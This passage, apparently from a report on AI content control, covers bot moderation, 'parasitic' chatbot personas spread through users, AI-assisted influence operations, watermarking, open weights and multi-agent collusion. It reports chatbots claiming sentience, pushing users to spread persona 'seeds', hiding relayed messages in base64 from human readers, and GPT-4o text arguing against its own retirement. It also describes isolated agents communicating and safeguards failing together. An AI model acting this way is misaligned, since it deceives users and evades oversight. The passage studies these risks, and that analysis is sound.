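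The number is small compared with the roughly 100,000 bot accounts that Reddit removes each day, according to MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because X was counting AI chatbots and Reddit's total presumably includes a lot of crude spam. Neither count shows what share of bots the company catches, so a rise in removals from one year to the next could mean better detection or just more bots.

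X still seemed to have many bots. In August it announced that it had found a network of 200,000 bot accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. The next month, *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) described accounts whose personalized replies and voice notes made it hard to tell whether a person, a chatbot or an AI agent was behind them. Even Arntz, who works for a security company, could say only that the accounts may have been using AI.

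X introduced its liveness check in October. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes the company's help page, which says the check applies to accounts flagged for "unusual or automated-looking activity". A person supervising a flirtatious account could avoid the flag by having it post at a human pace, or could pass the check if the account were flagged.

X also has mixed incentives. Hutchinson notes that it launched its own Grok-based bot accounts, which may have added to the problem. In an earlier article, *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026), he observed that social media companies were restricting AI-generated content while still encouraging people to use AI.

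Some other platforms punished a few large accounts instead of many small ones. In 2026, YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers for mass-produced videos. This may have reduced the reach of AI-generated material more than removing thousands of obscure accounts would have. Large channels are also easier to judge fairly, since a company can have someone watch the videos before it acts.

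Instagram announced its labelling rule on August 31. If the platform makes a mistake, limiting an account's recommendations does less damage than banning it, because the account keeps its followers and old posts. But the owner may take longer to notice and appeal than they would after a ban, because they may blame the quality of their posts when their audience stops growing.

Meta's wrongful bans drew more attention in 2026 than any other platform's. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but Meta rejected the appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 users have signed a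 petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

These users' cases show what can happen to a person when an automated decision goes against them, though they are not evidence about bot detection in particular, because Meta did not accuse the users of being bots. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, and she then lost the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and contacted Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened.

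Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It said older tools had issued the five bans the newspaper asked about. The company did not say how many mistakes the human staff made. If a 13% reduction applied to the 4.9 million people flagged in the illustration, about 4.3 million would still be flagged. How much that hurt them would depend mostly on how easily they could get a mistake reversed. In March, Meta had announced that AI would handle more of the appeals too.

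## People who pass on what an AI system writes

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's unreleased chatbot system LaMDA, told The Washington Post that LaMDA was sentient. He published a transcript that he and a collaborator had put together from several conversations, in which LaMDA described a fear of being turned off. He also said he had found LaMDA a lawyer because it asked for one. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him in July, but by then newspapers around the world had printed LaMDA's words.

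Google controlled LaMDA about as completely as a developer can. The public couldn't use the system, but one person with access believed in it enough to risk his job by making its text public.

Human relays like Lemoine weaken two checks at once. The developer's filters can examine the text only before the person copies it, without knowing where it will go next. The platform then receives the text from an account that belongs to a real person, who can pass any test for bots. People relay AI text in several ways, and they differ in how much anyone else can do about it:

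- Someone who quotes a chatbot, as Lemoine did, tells readers where the words came from, so readers can discount them.
- Someone who posts a chatbot's text as their own removes that warning, often without breaking the platform's rules.
- Someone who campaigns for a chatbot may want it to have rights, or want its developer to keep it running. They can do this entirely in their own words, so removing AI-written text would not end the campaign.
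- Someone who carries messages between two AI systems pastes one system's reply into the other and brings back the answer. To each developer, the other system's message looks like something the user typed.

### The accounts that Lopez found

All four appear in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on LessWrong (Lopez, 2025). Lopez set out to learn what chatbots were getting their most deluded users to do. She read through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and did so by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the search.

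Lopez found that psychosis was the exception. More often, people were posting on behalf of a persona (a character that a chatbot plays) that claimed to be self-aware and kept writing about spirals and recursion. Nearly all the cases seemed to start with GPT-4o. Lopez found almost none from before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, weeks before the flattering update that OpenAI rolled back. She suspects that an earlier update, from March 27, caused the surge. The users had often taken psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, or were interested in mysticism.

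Lopez describes a typical case month by month, although the timing varied and she arranged some stages to make the story clearer:

1. In April 2025, a user reports that their ChatGPT has "awakened".
2. In May, the user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long statement that the chatbot wrote. The account's earlier interests fade, and the user and the persona begin signing posts together as a "dyad".
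3. In June, the pair starts a project, such as a website, a new Reddit community, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights.
4. In July, the chatbot writes almost all of the account's comments, and the user may no longer add anything.
5. In August, after OpenAI removes GPT-4o, the posting declines and some users return to their old interests.

The projects often involve what these communities call seeds and spores. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. A spore is a saved description of one persona, which lets a user recreate it in a new chat or on another company's model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which Lopez wrote in March 2026, reports that users have moved personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. A developer can't delete a spore by wiping a chatbot's memory, because the user keeps it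 as an ordinary text file.

Users also let their chatbots talk to each other by copying the replies back and forth. "We are being used as copy and paste bots," one user joked. In one exchange, the chatbots switched to base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, so the users presumably could no longer read what they were pasting. When Lopez decoded the messages, she found rules against violence and a plan for spreading seeds through three posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two articles a week on Medium.

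Other messages consisted of emojis and alchemical symbols. Lopez gave one to several models without explaining it. Most found roughly similar themes, but one read it quite differently and another found no meaning in it. Such messages are a poor way for AI systems to communicate secretly.

Many of the manifestos were also meant to get these ideas into the training data of future models. Most projects probably reached few people. One user put a seed on GitHub, filmed it "activating" Microsoft's Copilot and opened a fundraiser, which raised nothing.

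Lopez's evidence is mainly what people chose to post. She saw few private conversations, and she picked the cases herself, so someone else might have counted different ones. In the 2026 article she estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project, which suggests the typical case was less dramatic than the month-by-month story.

### Thousands of people, or a million?

After publishing the essay, Lopez told readers that she had 115 confirmed cases, some without delusions, and guessed that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in total. She had little confidence in that range and elsewhere put the upper end in the tens of thousands.

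One reader argued that the real number of affected users could exceed a million, because most people write little or nothing online. If only one in a hundred posted about it, 10,000 people posting would imply a million affected. That would have been about one in 800 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users.

The answer depends on whether the personas make people more likely to post, and they seem to. Many of the accounts had been inactive beforehand, and Lopez thought that perhaps 30% were new. If the personas do have this effect, the people who post make up much more than 1% of those affected, and an estimate in the thousands is more plausible. But nobody can count silent users by searching Reddit. OpenAI could make a much better estimate by searching a random sample of its own chat records.

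The lower range is the relevant one for human relays, since people who never post aren't relaying anything. A few thousand people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users but enough to fill dozens of small communities with AI-written text.

### Who is responsible for the spread?

Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when the persona harms the user, usually by feeding false beliefs, while also getting the user to spread the persona. She thinks this most likely happens mostly without a plan, as with a biological parasite, but takes seriously the possibility that some personas do it deliberately. When a reader asked for data showing that most cases were harmful, she conceded that she might have overstated the claim and softened the wording.

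One critic replied that the users may simply be misguided altruists. Someone who believed that a conscious being was trapped in a chat window and needed help would naturally post its messages. The critic compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a peculiar text that makes its hosts build large halls and read it aloud, without mentioning what Christians believe.

Lopez answered that good motives don't make a relationship less parasitic, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy too. She also thought many users acted out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged.

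Other readers proposed that selection explains the spread. Chatbots produce an enormous variety of text, and people share the few conversations that encourage sharing, so such text can spread without any chatbot intending it. Selection explains why this text becomes common once it exists, but it explains less well why so many chatbots suggested spreading it in the first place.

The altruism reply seems right about why people post, but it doesn't explain where their beliefs came from, which matters for developer control. If the chatbot persuaded people that it was conscious, training the next model not to do so would prevent many new cases. But people who already held the belief and were looking for a chatbot to confirm it could switch to another company's model.

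### What later studies add

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of private conversations that Lopez mostly lacked. According to *The Spiral*, a blog post about the study, the researchers analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking.

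One user described by Moore and colleagues doubted a chatbot's claims of sentience and brought it articles and other people's accounts as evidence against them. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and convinced the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". This supports Lopez's account of where some of the beliefs come from. However, all 19 people in the study had reported harm, so it can't establish how common such conversations are.

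Lopez thinks the shared imagery is perhaps the best evidence that something in the models drives the pattern, since users with very different interests ended up writing about spirals. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) also finds recurring images of mirrors, portals and awakenings in these communities, but it cites Lopez for the importance of the spiral, so it only partly confirms her observation.

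An experiment without human users offers more independent support. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite messages until other AI agents would adopt them and pass them on. Themes of consciousness, persistence and resonance kept appearing, largely regardless of what the messages promoted. The models were recent enough that they may have learned some of this imagery from posts like the ones Lopez found.

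The experiment also suggests why human relays are useful for spreading such text. When agents retold a message in their own words, it often changed. After several retellings, one message about AI rights no longer mentioned rights and kept only the idea of a "chain of minds". The messages that lasted included instructions to copy them word for word, whereas a person who copies and pastes a message automatically preserves its wording.

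Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous in early 2026 for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious or denounced humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced these stories to their first appearances and attributed many of them to human influence. After the platform restarted, manifestos against humanity declined more than any other type of post. This is the paper's strongest evidence of this kind that the manifestos depended on people. Some of the Reddit text that Lopez attributes to personas could likewise reflect what users had asked for.

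### Fake journalists and an unwitting staff

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two influence campaigns that the company exposed in October 2026, one run from Russia and the other from Iran. People were clearly in charge of both campaigns. They used ChatGPT as a tool and got other people to publish the results.

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research group studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America and had a fictitious leader, Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The centre paid them salaries and published more than 60 articles, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s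 Network* (Lautman, 2026). Much of this was genuine research by the staff. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, and to a lesser extent to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings.

In another part of the campaign, the operators posed as education officials in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement had sided with the Nazis, and at least one school did. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the story spread from a Peruvian news outlet to a Polish one, and then to a Polish member of the European Parliament, who suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. In Bolivia, the government had to deny a fake recording in which a water company employee said the company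 was about to cut off La Paz's water.

Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

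OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and most score 1 or 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. OpenAI did not base its ratings solely on the operators' own claims, and some of the operators' reports to superiors took credit for events they hadn't caused.

Ben Nimmo, who investigates these campaigns for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps people produce more text and translate it better, but does not help them put it in front of an audience in a credible way. In the 2026 campaigns, editors, teachers and salaried researchers did that. AI wrote very little of the published material in the Russian case, so that campaign is better evidence of what human relays can do than of how persuasive AI is. AI contributed more to the Iranian articles, which had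 to read well enough for an editor to accept them.

### What the bans stopped

OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns. The bans cut off the operators' immediate access to ChatGPT for writing reports, pitches and comments, but did not remove articles already published. The Iranian articles had been appearing since July 2025. The website Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of them, took down the fake authors' pages. Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can post in the community section, still had one persona's posts up when NPR reported on the campaign.

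The bans may not keep the operators away for long. Both groups had already used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that returned to ChatGPT after the company exposed it in 2024, and that also tried to use other companies' AI tools to make YouTube videos.

Hosting the model did help OpenAI, because its investigators could read the operators' own progress reports. These described the campaign, including activities that didn't involve AI. OpenAI could then warn the public about those activities, even though it had no power to remove anything. A platform that saw only the finished articles would have had much less information.

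### Changing the model and removing the posts

A developer can still change the model after people have posted its text. Lopez reports in the CivAI article that about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about spirals since August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, while the rest continued. This is encouraging but weak evidence that removing the model helped. OpenAI restored it to paying users within days, people often lose interest in a topic over seven months, and Lopez had no comparison group.

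A different model can also help change someone's mind. One user had believed for six months that their ChatGPT might be conscious. Then they tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, which questioned ChatGPT's claims. When the user confronted ChatGPT, it said it had been trying to please them. Lopez doubts that this confession was any more reliable than the original claims, but it ended the user's belief.

Developers have a harder time reaching people who have moved a persona to another company's model or who campaign to bring an old model back. During the protest over GPT-4o, an OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that many of the messages he had received asking for its return were "clearly written by 4o". This doesn't prove that the model started the campaign, since users may have asked it to draft the messages, but its text was part of the argument over its own retirement.

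Community moderators can act without the developer. In Lopez's account, ordinary Reddit communities removed the personas' posts quickly, so most of their members saw little of the material. The users who had posted them created their own communities, where nobody would remove the posts. Moderation therefore reduced the audience but probably concentrated the believers in places where they met little disagreement.

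### Text that reaches later models

Developers train new models on text from the web, so an old model's words can outlast the product they came from. The best-documented example is Sydney, as Bing's chatbot called itself in the hostile, lovesick persona that Microsoft curbed in February 2023. People shared its conversations in news stories, on blogs and on social media.

Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, asked 12 models from five companies to write animal fairy tales with a hidden meaning, often about people and AI. Sometimes the only other instruction was "You are Sydney". Newer models could play the part from what they had learned in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even reproduced Sydney's habit of piling up short, nearly identical phrases, a habit that was probably a side effect of how Microsoft had set up the original.

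This shows that later models can take on the Sydney persona when asked, but not that it affects them otherwise. Milička and Bednářová also collected stories written without any persona, which could be used to look for such an effect, but they leave that analysis to others.

A small amount of text can introduce a false idea. In 2024, academics invented an eye condition and posted two obviously bogus papers about it. Language models later described it as a real condition to people asking for medical information, according to *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*. Lopez found far more than two manifestos, but they have to compete with everything else on the web about AI, whereas nothing else had been written about the invented condition.

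Lopez recommends that developers leave all such material out of training data. They could find much of it by searching for its vocabulary and symbols. Deciding what else to remove is harder, because news stories and critical essays quote the same text. If a developer removed those too, the next model would have less information about a problem its users might ask about. Lopez did not test the proposal. A fair test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the posts and one without, and compare how often each claimed to have awakened.

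### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds as its model writes. In one simple design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours the "green" half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. Ordinary text of T words should contain about T/2 of them, give or take chance. The detector measures how far the actual count, G, exceeds that:

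z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2).

Suppose 70% of the words in a watermarked reply are green. The table compares the whole reply with what might remain after a person uses it.

| Text | Green words | z | Ordinary text that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply, 200 words | 140 | 5.7 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million |
| The same reply, half of it reworded | 120 | 2.8 | About 1 in 350 |
| One quoted sentence, 20 words | 14 | 1.8 | About 1 in 17 |

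A detector would identify the complete reply with near certainty, but its result on the quoted sentence would not be strong enough evidence to safely accuse anyone. Even one false alarm in 350 is far too many on a platform with millions of posts a day.

Large companies can run a watermarking system. Google reported in 2024 that it had watermarked Gemini's replies and that users' ratings showed no loss of quality in a trial of about 20 million replies. The same year, OpenAI said it had developed an accurate text watermark but had not released it, partly because people could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. People running an influence campaign would have good reason to do this.

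A watermark also can't trace text that a model did not write. It would have missed most of the Social Research Center's articles, because staff wrote those themselves. It would have been reliable for the accounts that Lopez studied, but mostly unnecessary, since the users signed their posts with the persona's name.

Watermarking may be most useful in preparing training data. A developer could search its collected web pages for its own watermark and set aside long passages that an earlier model wrote, including those that users posted under their own names. To find text from a competitor's model this way, the developer would need the competitor's key or access to its detector.

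## Open weights and copies that cannot be recalled

A watermark works only while the developer controls the software that runs the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's watermark, system prompt or output classifier.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. OpenAI learned a lot about the Russian campaign it exposed in October 2026 from progress reports that the operators had written with ChatGPT. If they had used a downloaded model, OpenAI would not have seen those reports. A developer that finds a fault after publication, such as GPT-4o's flattery, can offer a corrected version, but the old one keeps running wherever people prefer it or don't bother to replace it. Many developers of open-weight models also sell access to a hosted copy, over which they keep all the usual controls.

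### The controls that remain

Suppose the charity downloads an open-weight model for its donation agent. The model's safety training comes with the file, so a model that learned not to invent statistics will behave the same way on the charity's computers until somebody trains that habit out of it. A survey of more than 8,000 repositories on the download site Hugging Face, cited in *Friend or Foe?* (2026), found a substantial and growing class of models that people had deliberately altered to undermine their safety training.

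Safety training still matters, because most people probably use a model without modifying it. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on claims from real influence operations by authoritarian states. The share of responses that neither preserved nor amplified the claim ranged from 9.3% for the worst model to 91.0% for the best, and model size did not explain the difference. Some of the better scores partly reflected a tendency to refuse harmless claims as well.

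A licence can forbid uses such as impersonating voters. That would probably restrain the charity, which has a name and a bank account and could be sued, but an anonymous operator in another country can ignore it. Some licences contain no such restrictions. Epoch AI, a research organization, lists the weights of several strong Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, as unrestricted. Revoking a licence, as California's AI Transparency Act sometimes requires, can make further use unlawful, but copies already downloaded will still run.

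Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, but this affects only people who have not downloaded it yet. Removal might work fairly well an hour after release, but a month later somebody will almost certainly have a copy to upload elsewhere.

Companies that rent out computers can shut down a customer's machines if they find out what the customer is running. Perez proposes giving authorities emergency power to order such interruptions. These orders would affect operators who rent hardware in a country that enforces them, but not operators who own their hardware. Social media platforms lose no control when a developer publishes a model's weights, since they never controlled the model. They can still remove the charity's account if they detect it.

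### Three months behind

The best open-weight models are close behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Developers may have reached these levels sooner with models they kept private.

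How far open-weight models lag depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months on Epoch's general index for the first part of 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October.

Ergo now matches Claude Fable 5 on a general index. The US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable in June, after a warning from Amazon, because officials were worried about its hacking ability. Ergo may not be as good at hacking, but if a similar worry arose about it, ordering Amazon to withdraw it would not remove it from use, because other people already have the weights.

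The largest models need expensive hardware. The table's figures are for an operator who compresses the weights to half a byte per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and uses data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Conversations take up more memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1, or a good laptop |
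| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 5 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model in June, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). It uses only 40 billion of its parameters at a time, which makes it faster, but the operator still has to store them all. A company or a government can easily afford five processors, or even 18. Most individuals can't, but they may soon be able to run a comparable model on cheaper hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

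### Does the lag make them less persuasive?

A model can be months behind in mathematics or programming and still be about as good at changing minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest relevant study, describes three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 open-weight and hosted models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with only 1.59 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

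The team also tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 conversations, so OpenAI could have cut off access to it. An operator who wanted to be independent of every developer would need an open-weight model to choose the replies, as well as conversations to train it on.

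*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared newer models directly. In its experiment, 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including the hosted Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and the open-weight DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. None of the differences between models was statistically significant, but with only about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

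The earlier paper *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that persuasiveness depends partly on the model. In one experiment, people taking a quiz for money chatted with a persuader who argued for a right or wrong answer. They went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hosted model, 67.5% of the time and with paid human persuaders 59.9% of the time. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model. Because the study tested only one model of each kind, in separate experiments, the difference between them is weak evidence about hosted and open-weight models in general.

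*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) is evidence that the lag matters. It reports a strong positive correlation between a model's general capability and its success at shifting opinions on nine controversial topics. But such a correlation could come mostly from the gap between weak and strong models, so it is weaker evidence about models a few months apart. Hosted models also differ in how persuasive they are. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models tested in November 2025.

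Users seem to like the best open-weight models almost as much as the best closed ones. On Arena, where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for one, Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with a rating of 1527, while the open-weight Kimi K3 had 1488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). At those ratings, people would be expected to prefer Gemini's reply to Kimi's about 56% of the time.

The gap in persuasiveness is therefore probably small, perhaps a point or two, although the models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier. In the 2026 experiment with elite debaters, the AI won by 4.6 points, so an AI two points weaker would still have won.

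### A campaign on its own servers

The best-documented influence campaign to use open weights relied on a small, old model. Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, which set up more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. Most posed as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Germany. Insikt Group, the research arm of a security company, believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence, which reportedly helped pay for his AI servers.

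Dougan complained at a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. Insikt Group thinks the network probably used one of two altered versions of Llama 3 8B to rewrite real news stories.

Independence had a drawback, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. The network's sites sometimes published the model's remarks to its operators along with the news. One article included a remark that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023.

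These mistakes were also useful evidence. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites and found leaked instructions or similar traces on 50 of those sites. One article ended with a checklist in which the model confirmed, point by point, that it had condemned President Macron and written positively about Putin. With a hosted model, the developer could have found such instructions in its own records, but here outsiders depended on the operators carelessly leaving traces in the published articles.

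Icard and colleagues also tested whether Llama had written the articles. When a language model is asked to rewrite a text, it tends to change less if an AI wrote the text, particularly a similar AI. All three suspected Llama models changed the network's articles less than they changed ordinary French journalism. But a model from the French company Mistral showed an even larger difference, so the test supports Insikt Group's conclusion but does not prove it.

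The AI-written articles may not have persuaded many people. They mostly made the sites look like working news outlets, so that the operators could later use them to publish fabricated stories, which social media influencers then spread. Only six of the 35 American-themed sites had carried such a story or been mentioned on social media. An 8-billion-parameter model was good enough for this, and a better one might not have made much difference.

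Meta could not have switched off any of this, but Akamai, an American firm, could have removed the American-themed sites, which Insikt Group traced to one of its servers. The operators had prepared for removals by putting copies of some French sites at other addresses. All 84 sites in the French collection have since shut down, but the model was unaffected and can write for new ones.

The network's requirements are not unusual. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), researchers ran political personas with small open-weight models on ordinary computers, where no provider could monitor them.

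### What happened to Tay's name

Microsoft permanently shut down its Tay chatbot but could not stop Gab from reviving the character. This is a weaker case of an AI system outlasting its withdrawal, because only the character survived. Microsoft never published the model, so Gab could copy only the name and picture and had to use a different model. Users do something similar when they move a saved persona to another company's chatbot. Galactica is closer to a true copy, because Meta left the code available when it closed the public demonstration after two days.

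### Stolen weights and proof of deletion

Weights are files, so an employee can leak them or an intruder can steal them. Whoever gets them can run the model as freely as if the developer had published it, without waiting three months for an open-weight model to catch up. A stolen unreleased model may not have had its safety training yet. If the thief keeps the file secret, fewer people get access than if it were published, but the developer may go on believing that it can still shut the model down.

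Getting a stolen copy back doesn't help, since the thief could have made another. You can easily prove that you have a model by running it, but there is no similar way to prove that you don't. This makes Anthropic's promise to preserve its retired models much easier to check than a promise to delete them would be.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The company had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. In a settlement with the commission announced in December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images it had collected through its facial recognition system, along with any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

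Both orders rely on people telling the truth. That is reasonable for a known company, because its executives could go to prison for lying and an investigator can examine its backups and access records. Rite Aid also had a list of business partners to contact, but a developer that has published its weights has no such list of the people who hold copies. If a regulator ordered the developer to delete the model, everyone else who had downloaded it could still have a copy. People may also have trained new models from the original, and an order would have to define which of those it covers.

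### The case for letting everyone have a copy

The main political argument for open weights is that nobody should be able to decide alone what a widely used model may say. xAI could change Grok's answers for everyone on X by editing a few lines of text. If the owner of an open-weight model makes a change like this, other people can keep running the earlier version, compare the two and publish what changed. If GPT-4o's weights had been open, its supporters could have kept using it without OpenAI's permission.

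Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe two dangers. If the largest models are much more persuasive than small ones, whoever controls them gains power. If small models can be made persuasive, many more people can run deceptive campaigns. Their results make the second danger look more serious. The results also weaken the argument that openness is needed to break a monopoly on persuasion, because the owners of the largest models have only a modest advantage.

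Open weights help researchers too. Icard's team could run the very models it suspected, and no company could retire them halfway through the study.

However, publishing weights spreads control unevenly. Few people will ever run a large model themselves, and those who do get whatever slant its developer trained into it. *Friend or Foe?* describes a slant that would be hard to notice, a political leaning that appears in response to the language of a question but stays hidden under neutral conditions. An operator with money and staff can retrain the model to remove such a leaning or, as Dougan wanted, to add one.

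Open weights are a good remedy when an owner abuses control over a model, but a poor one when the model itself is the problem, because then somebody has to be able to stop every copy. A developer could reduce this conflict by offering each new model only as a hosted service for several months before releasing its weights. That would be long enough to catch a fault like the flattery of April 2025, which OpenAI noticed within days. It might not be long enough to find out whether daily users are gradually ceasing to decide things for themselves.

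## AI systems that act together across accounts and developers

A developer that hosts its model can stop every copy of it, but can't stop other developers' models. If systems from several developers push people in the same direction, the pressure may continue after one developer stops its own.

### Collusion and two things that look like it

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In ordinary use, collusion means that parties secretly cooperate at someone else's expense. They may collude explicitly, by communicating, or tacitly, without any messages. A likely example of tacit collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using software to set prices in 2017. In markets with two competing stations, this raised profit margins by 28%.

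Someone who tells 200 AI accounts to praise a candidate is using them all to spread one person's message, though this can look like collusion between the accounts. Removing that person's access to the model stops them all. Definitions of collusion differ, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* counts central control as an explicit form of it.

Similar models can also behave alike without communicating. Three chatbots that learned from mostly the same web pages may all recommend the same bank. Blocking communication between them would not change their recommendations, so each developer would have to correct its own model.

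A reader who sees only the posts often can't tell these cases apart. Developers can sometimes tell from their records whether one customer wrote all the instructions, or whether one system's output kept appearing in another's input. People sometimes create that link by copying messages between chatbots. Developers can also run the models separately to see whether they still agree.

### When one switch is not enough

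If a political campaign runs 300 AI accounts on one hosted model, the model's developer can silence them all at once, even before working out whether they are colluding.

If the 300 accounts are split equally between three developers' models and one developer withdraws access, 200 keep running. Those 200 can restore the original number of posts by posting 50% more often. Perez describes this as a general difficulty with AI agents, because control is divided among many actors and stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. A platform could remove all 300 accounts without any developer's help, but only if they are all on that platform and it can find them. If some accounts use downloaded open-weight models, developers cannot stop all 300 by withdrawing access, even if they act together.

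Keeping agents apart is not a complete safeguard either. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face showed that agents meant to be isolated from one another can still communicate.

### Three checks with the same blind spot

A harmful campaign should be harder to miss when several companies are watching for it. If each of three companies misses one problem in ten and their failures are independent, all three will miss only one problem in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they all miss the same problems, one in ten still goes undetected, because the second and third companies catch nothing that the first missed.

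*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example, with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if the failures are perfectly correlated.

Even a small overlap between the companies' checks greatly weakens the protection they provide together. In the table, the three companies rely on the same check in some share of cases and on independent checks in the rest.

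| Share of cases with an identical check | Chance that all three miss the problem |
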